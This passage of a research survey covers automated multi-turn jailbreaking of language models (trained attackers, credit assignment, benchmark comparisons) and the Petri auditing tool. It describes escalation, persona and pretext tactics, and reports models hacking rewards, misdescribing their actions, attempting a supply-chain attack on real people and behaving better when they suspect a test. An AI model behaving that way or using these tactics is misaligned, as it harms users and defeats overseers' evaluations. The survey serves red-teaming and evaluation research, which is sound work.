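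The attacker marks off its reasoning and its message with special labels, but during training it stopped writing them correctly. About 60% of early conversations had a negative advantage, and penalizing everything in a failed conversation also penalizes correctly written labels. Almost all conversations were malformed within 40 training steps, and the reward collapsed. Guo and colleagues addressed this with *adaptive masking*, which leaves the labels out of the update when the advantage is negative and includes them when it is positive. This kept malformed conversations below 50% for most of training. Leaving the labels out of every update did not work, because training then never reinforced correct labels.

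The attacker trained only against Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Guo and colleagues then tried it on 12 other models from 2025 or earlier, with one unbranched conversation per HarmBench goal. It succeeded on 81.5% of goals on average, with 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 53.5% against GPT-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The next-best method, X-Teaming, averaged about 37%. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4o gave it the highest harm score. GPT-4o's ratings agreed substantially with those of three human experts on a sample of 132 replies.

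In smaller experiments on three targets, pruning by format and subject contributed more to success than branching did. Removing the pruning lowered the success rate by 25 points on average. Keeping the pruning but replacing the tree with separate conversations lowered it by 9.8 points.

DialTree's success rose as the researchers raised the turn limit from one to five, then dipped slightly at seven. They suspect that a single reward for a long conversation gives the attacker too little guidance. EMBER's success began to fall after one turn, but the experiments differ in task, target and training, so the cause of the difference is hard to isolate. DialTree's scoring also counts a harmful reply at any turn as a success, so a longer limit gives the attacker more chances. About a quarter of its test conversations produced a harmful reply at the first turn.

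### Which turn earned the result

Plain GRPO gives every message in a conversation the same credit. When a five-turn attack succeeds, training reinforces all five messages, even those that contributed nothing. When it fails, training penalizes a good opening along with the mistake that followed it. Deciding how much each message contributed is the problem of *credit assignment*.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured how unevenly turns contribute by deleting one earlier exchange at a time from finished conversations and having the target answer the final message again. In successful attacks, 47.1% of deletions made the final reply safe and the rest left it harmful. In failed attacks, 5.9% of deletions made the reply harmful, which suggests that the deleted exchange had helped keep it safe. These are rough estimates, because replies vary from sample to sample and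 some would have changed without any deletion. Also, if two turns serve the same purpose, deleting either one leaves the reply harmful, so the test labels both redundant even though the attack needs one of them.

The same two-turn tree shows how much the choice of credit rule matters. Suppose an attacker has tried each of the four paths once, and the judge's scores from 0 to 10 serve as rewards. The table shows how far each opening lies above or below the group average, before any division by σ:

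| Credit for the opening comes from | Opening A | Opening B |
|---|---|---|
| The reply to that message only | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| The final reply only | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| The reply to that message plus all later replies | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Judging a message by its own reply leads to the greedy mistake. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) assigns credit this way. It treats each turn as a separate training example, and a message that draws a refusal gets almost no reward, whatever happens later. The feedback is frequent and clear, but a harmless question that prepares for a later request also gets little reward.

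Using only the final reply correctly favours B, but it is noisy, because training also discourages B whenever a poor follow-up comes after it. In *SEMA*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept this noise and simplify the problem. Their attacker writes all its messages in advance, without seeing any replies, so the whole script counts as one action. The search is also smaller, since the attacker explores only messages rather than every combination of messages and replies. It succeeded on 75.0% of HarmBench goals across three targets. The paper's headline figure is 80.1% on AdvBench, but the attacker was trained on 80% of AdvBench. Longer scripts helped up to seven turns and hurt at ten, perhaps because the 3-billion-parameter attacker in that test could not write good scripts of that length.

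TROJail, first posted in December 2025 under the name RL-MTJail, keeps the final score and adds two hand-designed rewards for individual turns. One penalises messages so blatant that the target refuses, and the other rewards replies that move towards the goal.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *MJ*, add up the scores from each turn onwards. If r_t is the score at turn t and R_t is the sum of that score and all later ones, then

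R_t − mean(R_t) = [r_t − mean(r_t)] + [R_(t+1) − mean(R_(t+1))].

The first bracket is the immediate credit and the second is the future credit. Unlike plain GRPO, this rule never rewards a message for harm that occurred before it. In the small tree, the rule favours A at first because paths through A collect more points on average. If the attacker still tries B often enough to learn to follow it with D, the preference reverses, because B is then worth 1 + 10 = 11 and A at most 4 + 5 = 9.

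Park and colleagues' attacker succeeded on 98.3% of goals on average against four small open models, with three attempts of up to five turns each. Their reproduction of SEMA reached 86.6%, and TROJail's published results average 86.2%. But adding up scores at every turn also rewards their attacker for getting harmful replies early, and the measure counts success at any turn. Its successful attacks first succeeded at turn 1.67 on average, compared with 3.06 for SEMA, which is rewarded only for the final reply. When the researchers counted only the last reply of a single attempt, the two attackers scored about the same on the model they had trained against (71.4% and 71.1%), but Park and colleagues' attacker still led on the other targets, by 57.2% to 43.9%. Better credit assignment may well help, but part of the 12-point gap over SEMA in the main results comes from counting success at any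 turn, which favours Park and colleagues' attacker.

He and colleagues use their deletion test during training in a method called TRACE. It starts with the usual advantage for the conversation and gives a larger share of it to turns whose removal makes the final reply less harmful. This requires up to four extra calls to the target for each successful five-turn conversation. In failed conversations, TRACE gives a larger share of the penalty to messages that stray from the subject or are unusually harmful or mild for that stage of a successful attack. It adds a further penalty to any message that draws a refusal.

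Adding these parts one at a time to the same attacker gives the cleanest evidence that credit assignment helps. Average success rose from 72.4% with plain GRPO to 77.5% with credit for successes, 81.6% with blame for failures and 85.0% with the refusal penalty. TROJail scored 70.0% in the same comparison, slightly below plain GRPO, so turn-level rewards do not always help. The "about 25%" improvement in the abstract is a relative gain over TROJail, for a version of TRACE trained against two targets at once.

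### Two levels of decision

Belaire and colleagues approach credit assignment by splitting the attacker in two. A high-level policy chooses a *guide*, such as a persona or a style of questioning, and a low-level policy writes the message token by token. The value model from the first section evaluates the guides. At each turn the reward is

harm score of the reply − harm score of the attacker's message,

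so the attacker does best when an innocent-looking message brings out a harmful answer.

The low-level policy also needs an estimate of which words mattered. The program gets this by blanking out one or two important tokens in the message and measuring how the harm classifier's scores change. The target does not answer the altered message, so this measures the words' effect on the classifier's scores for the exchange, not on the target. He and colleagues' deletion test takes more computation, but it queries the target again.

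Dividing the attacker into levels seems to matter a great deal. With up to 30 turns, the full system succeeded on 95.0% of HarmBench goals against Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 35.0% for the low-level policy alone. Belaire and colleagues also show that some apparently multi-turn attacks barely use the history. They tested targets given the whole conversation and "myopic" targets given only the latest message, for which five turns amount to five separate prompts. Within five turns, WildTeaming, an older method, succeeded 65.0% of the time against the myopic Llama model, but only 10.3% when the model had the earlier messages. The hierarchical attacker's success rate fell less, from 75.2% to 62.5%, and against the newer GPT-5.4-mini it rose from 35.0% to 41.0% with the full history.

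Results from different papers cannot be reliably ranked against each other. Against GPT-oss-20B on HarmBench, Feng and colleagues report 39.0% for SEMA, while Park and colleagues' reproduction scored 0% with the same judge but a larger set of goals. A fair ranking would require the same budgets, judges and implementations.

### When the reward misses the goal

A trained attacker will exploit any gap between its reward and the behaviour the tester had in mind. In one version of EMBER's jailbreaking task, the reward measured how closely the target's reply matched a given harmful sentence. One-turn attackers succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 90.9% of the time by that measure, but only 59.5% of the time according to a judge that assessed the reply's meaning. The rates differed because a target could repeat the sentence to condemn it.

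Feng and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they rewarded their attacker only for avoiding refusals. It learned to ask harmless questions that the target never refused, such as how to write algorithms, and none of its attacks succeeded. Their full reward multiplies a score for staying on the original goal by the sum of scores for risk and detail, so a reply on another subject earns little however detailed it is.

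Testers can reduce the problem by using one judge for training and another for the final measurement, as EMBER, DialTree and Park and colleagues do. He and colleagues used the same classifier for both in their main results, then confirmed TRACE's lead with two other judges. Some targets do not require a language-model judge. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a similar training loop with a replaceable scorer, which can be a fixed rule or a small classifier. In one application, the attacker tries to hide personal data from a detector, and the reward comes from the detector's confidence.

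### Convergence on one pattern

Maximising the average reward also discourages variety. If one tactic works 60% of the time and another works 50% of the time, an attacker gets the highest average by using only the first. The results then omit the model failure that the second tactic triggers, even though that failure is common.

EMBER's attackers behaved much like this. In the self-affirmation task, the one-turn attacker for Llama 3.1 8B always declared the answer wrong and demanded an admission. The one for Qwen3-8B always accused the target of confusing two concepts, and the one for Mistral always stated a wrong answer in the same form as the right one. Huang and colleagues classified all the messages for each target under a single pattern, whereas the older handwritten tests used at least three.

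A high success rate therefore shows that the target has at least one serious weakness, but not how many others it has. In the notation of the first section, the rate estimates p_D for a very narrow D, the trained attacker's own messages. If the developer fixes that weakness and runs the same attacker again, the rate may drop to nearly zero while other weaknesses remain, so the developer has to retrain the attacker after every fix. A low rate is also ambiguous, because the target may be robust or training may have settled on a tactic that doesn't work well.

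Several changes to training can widen the search. Huang and colleagues trained separate attackers on single examples, and the attackers settled on different patterns, some of which worked poorly on the full test set. Feng and colleagues also saw different runs arrive at different schemes. In DialTree, conversations were much less repetitive with four branches per turn than with one, but repetition rose again with eight as similar messages began to reappear. The guides in Belaire and colleagues' system raised a diversity score from 0.55 to 0.92.

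These scores measure variety in wording or general meaning, and two messages can differ in both while exploiting the same weakness. People can identify the tactics better by reading the messages. Guo and colleagues found several that were absent from DialTree's 397 starting conversations, including false pretexts, gradual escalation and switching between languages. Red-teamers already knew about these tactics, but the attacker arrived at them without examples in its red-teaming data.

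The choice of training target also matters. An attacker that He and colleagues trained against GPT-oss-20B succeeded only 56.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B. Training against both models at once gave better results on both. DialTree's success after training against one tiny model shows that an attacker trained on a single target can work against others, but testers cannot count on this.

A weaker attacker can still be worth running because it may find failures that a stronger one misses. EMBER's two-turn attackers had a much lower average success rate on jailbreaking than its one-turn attackers, but Huang and colleagues report that they always found failures the one-turn attackers had missed.

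## Petri: an auditing agent that rewinds and branches conversations

Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions) needs much less preparation than EMBER or DialTree, which can't train an attacker until someone has defined the failure precisely enough to turn it into a reward. With Petri, a tester describes a situation in a few sentences of plain English, a language model without special training acts it out with the target, and another model scores the transcript. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Petri as open-source software in October 2025 and says a tester can examine a new hypothesis with only minutes of hands-on work.

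The current major version, Petri 3, dates from May 2026. Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation tools, so that the results would not depend on any AI company. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, relies on it to check whether they would sabotage AI research.

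### From a written scenario to a set of scores

Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the code documentation, describes an audit that runs as follows:

1. The tester writes a *seed instruction*, which describes the scenario and the behaviour to look for.
2. The auditor model plans the scenario, writes the target's standing instructions, declares any tools the target may use and sends a first user message.
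3. The target replies or calls a tool. No real code runs, because the auditor makes up the tool's result.
4. The auditor reads the output and sends another user message or tool result, changes the available tools, or rolls the conversation back to an earlier point.
5. The audit stops when the auditor ends it or reaches the turn limit.
6. A judge model reads the whole transcript and gives it a score from 1 to 10 on each of several *dimensions*, such as deception or sycophancy, with a written reason that cites particular messages.

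The auditor therefore controls much more of the history than a jailbreak attacker does. Its move u_t, in the notation of the first section, can be a user's message, an email the target "finds", or an error from a program that doesn't exist.

Rolling back works like Crescendo's backtracking, except that Petri's auditor can return to any earlier checkpoint for any reason and compare several continuations. The target's context doesn't include the other branches, so repeated attempts alone don't make it suspicious.

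The documentation's running example is a user at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll back, leave out the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. In the illustrative scoring, the target scores 6 for unprompted sycophancy because it helped after the softer request "despite flags in the original user message". That score is fair only if the softer message kept some of the warning signs. The judge reads all the branches in a single marked timeline, so it could penalise the target for ignoring warning signs that the rollback had removed.

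Branching also makes a score harder to read as a rate. Suppose a target behaves badly in 5% of branches, independently of one another. An audit with eight branches will then contain bad behaviour

1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%

of the time. This is useful for finding examples and misleading for estimating how common they are. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) switches rollback off for this sort of reason, so that each audit is a single conversation of at most 30 auditor turns.

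### Misconduct without a harmful request

Much of the behaviour Petri looks for is harmful only in relation to the rest of the conversation, whereas a jailbreak search looks for a reply that the target should never give to anybody. For example, "All the tests passed" is a lie if an earlier tool result reported a failure, but a judge that saw only the last reply would miss it. EMBER's self-affirmation task was somewhat similar in this respect, but its attacker pursued one known failure, while a Petri audit can find behaviour that the seed did not mention.

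Petri's first release covered cooperation with harmful requests, as well as deception, sycophancy (putting agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy), encouragement of delusions, resistance to being shut down, power-seeking and *reward hacking* (meeting a task's literal requirements but not its intent).

In Anthropic's case study on whistleblowing, some models tried to report wrongdoing without being asked. The auditor gave each target a routine job in a fictional company, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. How often the models tried to report it depended on how much freedom their instructions gave them and whether the company's leaders were involved. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored about 0.25 in the original scenario and below 0.05 when its instructions did not grant it autonomy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored about 0.8 in the original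 scenario.

Some models also tried to report companies for dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm. This also raises a concern about the method, since an auditor that writes stories may measure how a model continues them.

### Results so far

In October 2025 Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for overall misaligned behaviour, about 0.15, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o scored between about 0.42 and 0.44. Anthropic called the exercise "very provisional" and noted that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison.

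Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds. Two auditors ran each of the 181 seeds once per target model, and three judges scored the transcripts, which gave 1,086 sets of scores for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for acting without instructions and then misdescribing what it had done. The scores are useful for comparing models but are a poor measure of how often a model misbehaves in use. They depend on the share of seeds that could bring out a given behaviour, which Anthropic admits is largely arbitrary.

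More recent figures come from *system cards*, the test reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's cards include an "automated behavioral audit". The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview lists comparisons using Petri as a separate part of this audit, so not all of the audit's scores come from the public tool. In July, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the audit, and in September it reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5.1.

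### Weak auditors and fallible judges

An audit may find little harm only because the auditor is weak. *ANCHOR* (2026) compares Petri with an auditor trained by imitation and reinforcement learning to find harmful behaviour in agents that work through a command line. Against Claude Haiku 4.5, Petri with an untrained Qwen3-235B as auditor reached a harm and risk score of 13.0. A trained version of the same model reached 82.1 in ANCHOR's own framework. Giving Petri the same tasks and a stronger auditor did not close the gap. These results show that an audit with a low score can miss a great deal of harm that the target could be led to. They do not show that Petri is six times worse at finding deception, because the score is ANCHOR's own and rewards the kind of harm its auditor was trained to find.

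Judges also make errors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported at the launch that the judge may be built on the same model as the target and may penalise ambiguous answers too heavily. Using several judges helps, as does checking for favouritism. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, describes one such check, in which trends were consistent whether Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview itself did the investigating. Petri's judge also scores the audit, flagging failed scenarios and conversations stuck in a loop, and Meridian Labs advises testers to check these flags first. According to Meridian Labs' change log, when a judge refuses to score a transcript, Petri 3 keeps the transcript but records no score. If judges refuse the most disturbing transcripts most often, the average of the remaining scores will look too good.

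### Making the scenarios more believable

An auditor that invents a company, its staff and its software as it goes along will sometimes produce unrealistic users or inconsistent tools. Anthropic distinguishes these avoidable clues that the scenario is a test from clues the test needs, such as giving the target unusual authority or conflicting goals, because removing those would also remove the temptation being studied.

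Petri 2.0 tackled the avoidable clues in two ways. Researchers rewrote the seeds with more concrete background, and a *realism classifier* now checks what the auditor is about to send and requests a rewrite if it looks implausible. On Claude models, *evaluation awareness*, here measured by how often the target said it was in a test, fell as follows:

| Change | Median relative drop |
|---|---|
| Rewritten seeds | 21.7% |
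| Realism classifier | 37.2% |
| Both | 47.3% |

These are relative drops, so roughly half of the original awareness remained. Anthropic expected unspoken suspicion to fall too but had no concrete evidence of how much. For most targets, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar, which could mean that realism had little effect on those targets or that the audits were still too easy to recognise. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The transcripts suggested that some had failed to notice the opportunity, which now came later and among more mundane material. These models get the same good score as models that noticed the opportunity and declined it.

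In March 2026, Anthropic introduced the *realism win rate*, which measures how realistic audits are without relying on the target's own remarks. A judge model sees an audit transcript beside a real one and has to pick out the audit. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so 50% would mean it was guessing. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) cites earlier work in which giving the auditor a library of codebases to draw on made the audits more realistic.

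Two later approaches replace invented material with real material. Dish, an add-on to Petri 3, runs the target inside a real coding product, and according to Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish*, the auditor then gives up control of the system prompt and tools. This narrows the search. For example, the 2026 realism experiments used only the 12 seeds that best suited a coding agent. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an auditor continue real coding sessions taken from public records. Anthropic did something similar for Mythos 5 with its own internal sessions. The opening history is then real, but the auditor still has to invent what follows.

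### When the target suspects a test

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, despite these efforts. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee were weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), one finding was that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

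A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Test results also don't show how often the model considers this in ordinary work. If it suspected a test just as often there, and behaved well whenever it did, its good behaviour would carry over. The danger is a model that can tell tests from ordinary work and behaves better in tests.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent audits and find no misconduct. If suspicion has no effect on behaviour, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate in such scenarios is below

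1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.3%.

Now suppose that the target suspects a test in 96% of runs and always behaves well when it does. Only 40 runs carry any information about its behaviour when it is not suspicious, and the bound rises to

1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%.

Even that assumes the 40 runs are typical. They may be the ones with the least temptation, since a scenario with an obvious chance to misbehave is more likely to look like a test.

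The true bound depends on how much suspicion changes behaviour, and there is little evidence on this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. In a task with a planted opportunity to cheat, the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If suspicion reduced misconduct by the same proportion in the 1,000 audits as it did for Fable 5.2, the bound would be about 1.3%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that the effect is now large enough to matter.

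Anthropic publishes a related measure, for which investigators with access to the model's internal activity look for signs that it treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the system card for giving almost no estimate of how much these choices changed or in which direction. That criticism seems right, because without the estimate a reader cannot tell whether a clean audit supports a bound near 0.3% or one near 7%. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

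A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation is much less of a problem when the search finds misconduct. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against real people uninvolved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

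Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. More audits of the same kind will not resolve this, because models would behave well in them under either explanation. Running each scenario with and without an explicit sign that it is a test, as peralice did, would at least measure how much that sign changes the models' behaviour.

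## MT-JailBench: comparing attacks under equal budgets and judges

Differences in budgets and judges can badly distort comparisons between published attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine an extreme example from older work on single prompts. One method scored 89% against a Llama 2 model and its rival scored 31%, but the first method's score came from the best of 392 replies per goal and the rival's from a single reply. A prompt that works only 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 independent draws with probability

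1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 98%.

MT-JailBench, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2026, runs several multi-turn attacks under the same conditions to see how much of their reported advantage remains.

### Five attacks, taken apart

MT-JailBench splits every attack into five modules. The *strategy* is the overall plan, such as a persona or a route from background questions to the goal. *Prompt generation* turns the plan into messages, and an *evaluation function* scores the replies. *Flow control* decides whether to continue, retry the turn, restart or stop, and *prompt refinement* rewrites a message before a retry. The modules connect in a standard way, so a tester can replace one without changing the others.

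Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Crescendo, which escalates gradually and retries after refusals, and four other attacks:

- *Chain of Attack* writes several sequences of messages in advance and picks one. It moves on when a reply is closer in meaning to the harmful goal than the previous reply was, and closer than the reply the target gives without any conversation history.
- *Foot-In-The-Door* also plans in advance, moving in small steps from a harmless request to the harmful one. If the target refuses, it can insert a smaller step.
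- *ActorBreaker* lists "actors" connected with the goal and writes a series of questions around one of them. If the series fails, it restarts with another actor.
- *X-Teaming* uses language models to plan a list of strategies, each with a persona and a turn-by-turn outline. It writes each message after reading the conversation so far, and if one strategy fails it restarts with the next.

The main comparison tested attacks on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models, with 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench as goals. Conversations could last up to five turns. In the *abundant* setting, which followed each attack's original design, an attacker had up to 50 interactions with the target per goal, so X-Teaming could try ten strategies and ActorBreaker could try five actors. The *limited* setting allowed ten interactions, at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

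### What happened to the rankings

These are the success rates on GPT-4o. "Own judge" means the judge the attack used, and "three judges" means all three judges in the study had to record a success.

| Attack | Abundant, own judge | Limited, own judge | Abundant, three judges | Limited, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
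| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

With the smaller budget, ActorBreaker lost more than half of its successes because it could no longer switch actors. Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9% on GPT-5, a larger drop than on GPT-4o. Crescendo's success rate changed little on three of the four targets and rose by five points on GPT-4o. That rise is probably mostly chance, since it amounts to eight goals out of 159 and a smaller budget is unlikely to help an attacker.

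Attack success also depends on budget for newer models. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026), a study of how many early turns an attack can do without, gave failed five-turn attacks another five turns. This raised ActorBreaker's success rate against Gemini 3.8 Flash from 26.4% to 46.5%, and X-Teaming's against GPT-5.6 Luna from 13.8% to 22.0%.

Even the limited setting does not quite equalise the number of calls, because MT-JailBench counts an exchange and the steps around it as one interaction. Chain of Attack's flow control also needs a reply that the target gives without seeing the conversation history, so one interaction can involve two calls to the target.

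The choice of judge had an even larger effect. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree, and its rate on every other target fell by at least 59 points. All three judges were GPT-4o with different instructions, so the differences in instructions were enough to cause the drop. The success rate for Foot-In-The-Door's conversations was less than half as high under Chain of Attack's judge as under Foot-In-The-Door's own. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a judge written for one attack may overestimate that attack's success.

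However, the three-judge figures are somewhat unfair to Foot-In-The-Door. An attack normally stops when its own judge reports a success. With a lenient judge, it may stop at a reply that the other judges reject, even if another turn would have produced one they accepted. Crescendo, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming used the strictest of the three judges throughout, so this affected them less. A fairer test would use the same judge for every attack, both during the conversation and at the end.

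With both controls in place, Crescendo came first on three of the four targets. On the fourth, GPT-5, X-Teaming succeeded on 25.2% of goals and Crescendo on 18.3%. With only 159 goals, the gap between two such rates has a 95% margin of error of about nine or ten points if we treat the two sets of results as independent. So the order of the top two is unsettled, but both are clearly ahead of ActorBreaker and Foot-In-The-Door on GPT-4o.

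### A stricter judge can also be wrong

Zhang and colleagues did not check their judges against human reviewers, so agreement among the three shows only that a success meets several definitions. *MultiBreak*, the benchmark of scripted conversations from the first section, did check its judges against people. For the same attacks on a small DeepSeek model, the success rate was 83.3% when judged by Llama Guard (a safety classifier) and 26.6% when judged by a GPT judge. People agreed with Llama Guard on 77% of a sample of those replies and with the GPT judge on only 13%, although Llama Guard also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless. For replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, people agreed with the GPT judge more often than with Llama Guard (89% against 78%).

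A judge whose accuracy varies by target can make equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time on two models, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. If TPR and FPR are 0.9 and 0.3 on one model, its measured rate is 60%. If they are 0.76 and 0.16 on the other, its measured rate is 46%. Using the same judge for both models does not remove this error, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack.

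### Which modules make an attack strong

Zhang and colleagues next tested which component contributed most to Crescendo's strength. With GPT-4o as the target, they replaced its prompt generator with each of the other generators, kept the best one, and then did the same for refinement and flow control. Prompt generation mattered most. Every replacement for Crescendo's generator lowered the success rate substantially, while changes to refinement and flow control had moderate effects.

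The generators from Crescendo and X-Teaming, which write each message after reading the conversation so far, did better than the three that plan every message in advance. Reacting to the target's replies may explain this, but the generators also differ in other ways, and the researchers had to simplify several modules to make them work together. Foot-In-The-Door, for instance, lost one of its two ways of responding to a refusal.

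A further experiment tested whether an attacker needs a list of different strategies. It compared X-Teaming's generator, which followed a new strategy in each run, with Crescendo's, which kept the same strategy and relied on random variation in the attacker model's wording. Both used X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. Crescendo's generator had most of its successes within the first few runs, while X-Teaming's improved more gradually. After 15 runs, the two had succeeded on a similar number of goals.

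The list of strategies may have helped so little because it added little variety to the messages. By a measure of similarity, X-Teaming's opening messages varied slightly more from run to run than Crescendo's, but the difference nearly disappeared when averaged over all turns, perhaps because every conversation was heading for the same harmful goal. The list might still reveal more kinds of weakness even though it did little for success rates, but the experiment did not measure this.

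Finally, the researchers combined Crescendo's prompt generation with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control to make a new attack, CrescendoX. With up to 20 interactions per goal and no restarts, it beat both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 targets. On GPT-5 it succeeded 38.7% of the time, compared with 25.2% for Crescendo and 32.7% for X-Teaming. Some margins were tiny, such as a single goal over Crescendo on Gemini 3 Pro. The two exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, where Crescendo did better than CrescendoX and X-Teaming succeeded on only 3.1% and 0.6% of goals. The researchers chose the combination from tests on GPT-4o alone, so its success on so many other models is good evidence that the module tests identified real strengths.

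### Five turns or five tries?

MT-JailBench compares multi-turn attacks only with one another, so it cannot show whether the conversation itself helps. *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (August 2025) makes the sceptical case, claiming that multi-turn attacks are roughly equivalent to repeating single-turn attempts. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five is

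1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

A five-turn attack that succeeds 67% of the time would then look more than three times as strong as a single prompt, even if the conversation contributed nothing. Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) report a gap of this kind in *AutoAdv*, where the attacker succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with up to five. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 88% of the time, so the figures alone are no evidence that the conversation helped.

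The simple formula assumes that every goal is equally difficult, though. If one goal in five always succeeds and the others never do, the average is also 20%, but it stays at 20% however often the attacker tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, let the chance of success vary between goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The expected success rate after N attempts is then

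ASR@N = 1 − [b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + N − 1) / (a + b + N − 1)].

With a = 0.25 and b = 1, the average for one attempt is again 20%, but five attempts reach only 41% because the extra attempts go mostly to goals that are hard to achieve.

Real retries can gain even less. *MultiBreak* repeatedly replayed conversations from Scale AI's human testers against GPT-4.1-mini. Success, as judged by Llama Guard, rose from 40% with one try to 50% with five. It would have reached 92% if every conversation had an independent 40% chance of success on each try. A tester therefore has to run the repeated attempts, because calculating their success from the average one-try rate can make the baseline look far too strong.

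Repeated attempts can still be effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each prompt unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with the randomness of its replies set high, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best specialised jailbreak in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, under a different judge. But Llama 2 is old, and the 83% figure overstates how much real harm resampling produced, because many of the prompts asked for nothing that a provider's rules would forbid.

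A fair test of the sceptical claim needs to give both attackers the same goals, the same version of the target with the same settings, and the same number of calls, including retries, restarts and side queries. It also needs to use the same judge and the same rule for combining attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026), for example, counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds. Under that rule, five independent attempts with a 20% chance of success each score 0.03%, compared with 67% if one success is enough. The single-prompt attacker should also be able to read each refusal and rewrite its request before starting afresh, because otherwise only the multi-turn attacker can learn from failure.

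Comparing attacks at several budgets also helps. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that a method that randomly changes the prompt did worse than a trained prompt writer on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Testing at only one of these budgets would have misled anyone using the other about which method works better.

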